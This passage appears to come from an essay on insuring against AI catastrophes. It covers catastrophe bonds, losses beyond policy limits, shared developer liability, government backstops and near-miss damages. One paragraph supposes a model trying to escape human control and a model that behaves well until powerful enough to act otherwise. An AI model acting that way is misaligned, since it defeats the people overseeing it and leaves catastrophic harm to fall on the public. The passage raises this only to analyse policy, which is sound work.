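Nobody has yet issued a catastrophe bond for AI risk. Leung and colleagues say the main obstacle is the lack of an accepted trigger. A court judgment measures the damage accurately but can take years, while an event that can be measured at once, such as an outage, may not match the damage. Trout and colleagues add that the bond can't replace careful risk assessment, because somebody has to do that assessment before the bond can be sold. Even in the cyber market, catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5 percent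 of cover.

### Losses that nobody could pay

The price of a bond or policy also doesn't reflect damage above its limit. If two developers each have a 2 percent yearly chance of causing at least $500 million of damage, a $500 million bond should cost them the same, even if one of them could cause $1 trillion of damage. According to the bond proposal, the market could grow to as much as $5 billion within years, but Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, or 3,200 times as much.

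Friedman's proposal in Lawfare would cover more of the damage from extreme AI disasters by making other developers share whatever the responsible company couldn't pay. If a developer caused $100 billion of damage and had $40 billion, four others might owe $15 billion each. This would give developers a strong reason to care about how the least careful company behaves, but any damage beyond their combined assets would still go uncompensated.

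A government could cover the losses above that, as it does for nuclear reactors. Trout and colleagues suggest that it could demand better security in return and share results from classified tests with insurers. This would help insurers price the lower layers. But the government would then bear the most extreme losses, without a market price to indicate how likely they were.

The risk of human extinction doesn't affect the price of a catastrophe bond. An investor who dies with everyone else has no use for the money, and so has no reason to ask for a higher coupon to cover that risk. If the yearly chance of a covered disaster were 2 percent and the yearly chance of extinction another 1 percent, investors would price the bond for only the 2 percent.

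Weil replies that the same precautions often reduce both risks. Containment and monitoring would help prevent another break-in like the one at Hugging Face, and would also help against a model trying to escape human control. This is a good argument for having insurers inspect developers. The argument is weaker for a model that behaves well until it is powerful enough to do otherwise, because such a model might lead to no insurance claims before the catastrophe.

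Weil also proposes that courts impose extra damages after a near miss, in proportion to the catastrophe the developer nearly caused. If an incident had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, the developer would owe $10 billion. Insurers might then have to take extreme risks into account, because the damages would be due before a catastrophe, when they could still be collected. But to set the amount, the court would have to decide whether the chance had been 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000.
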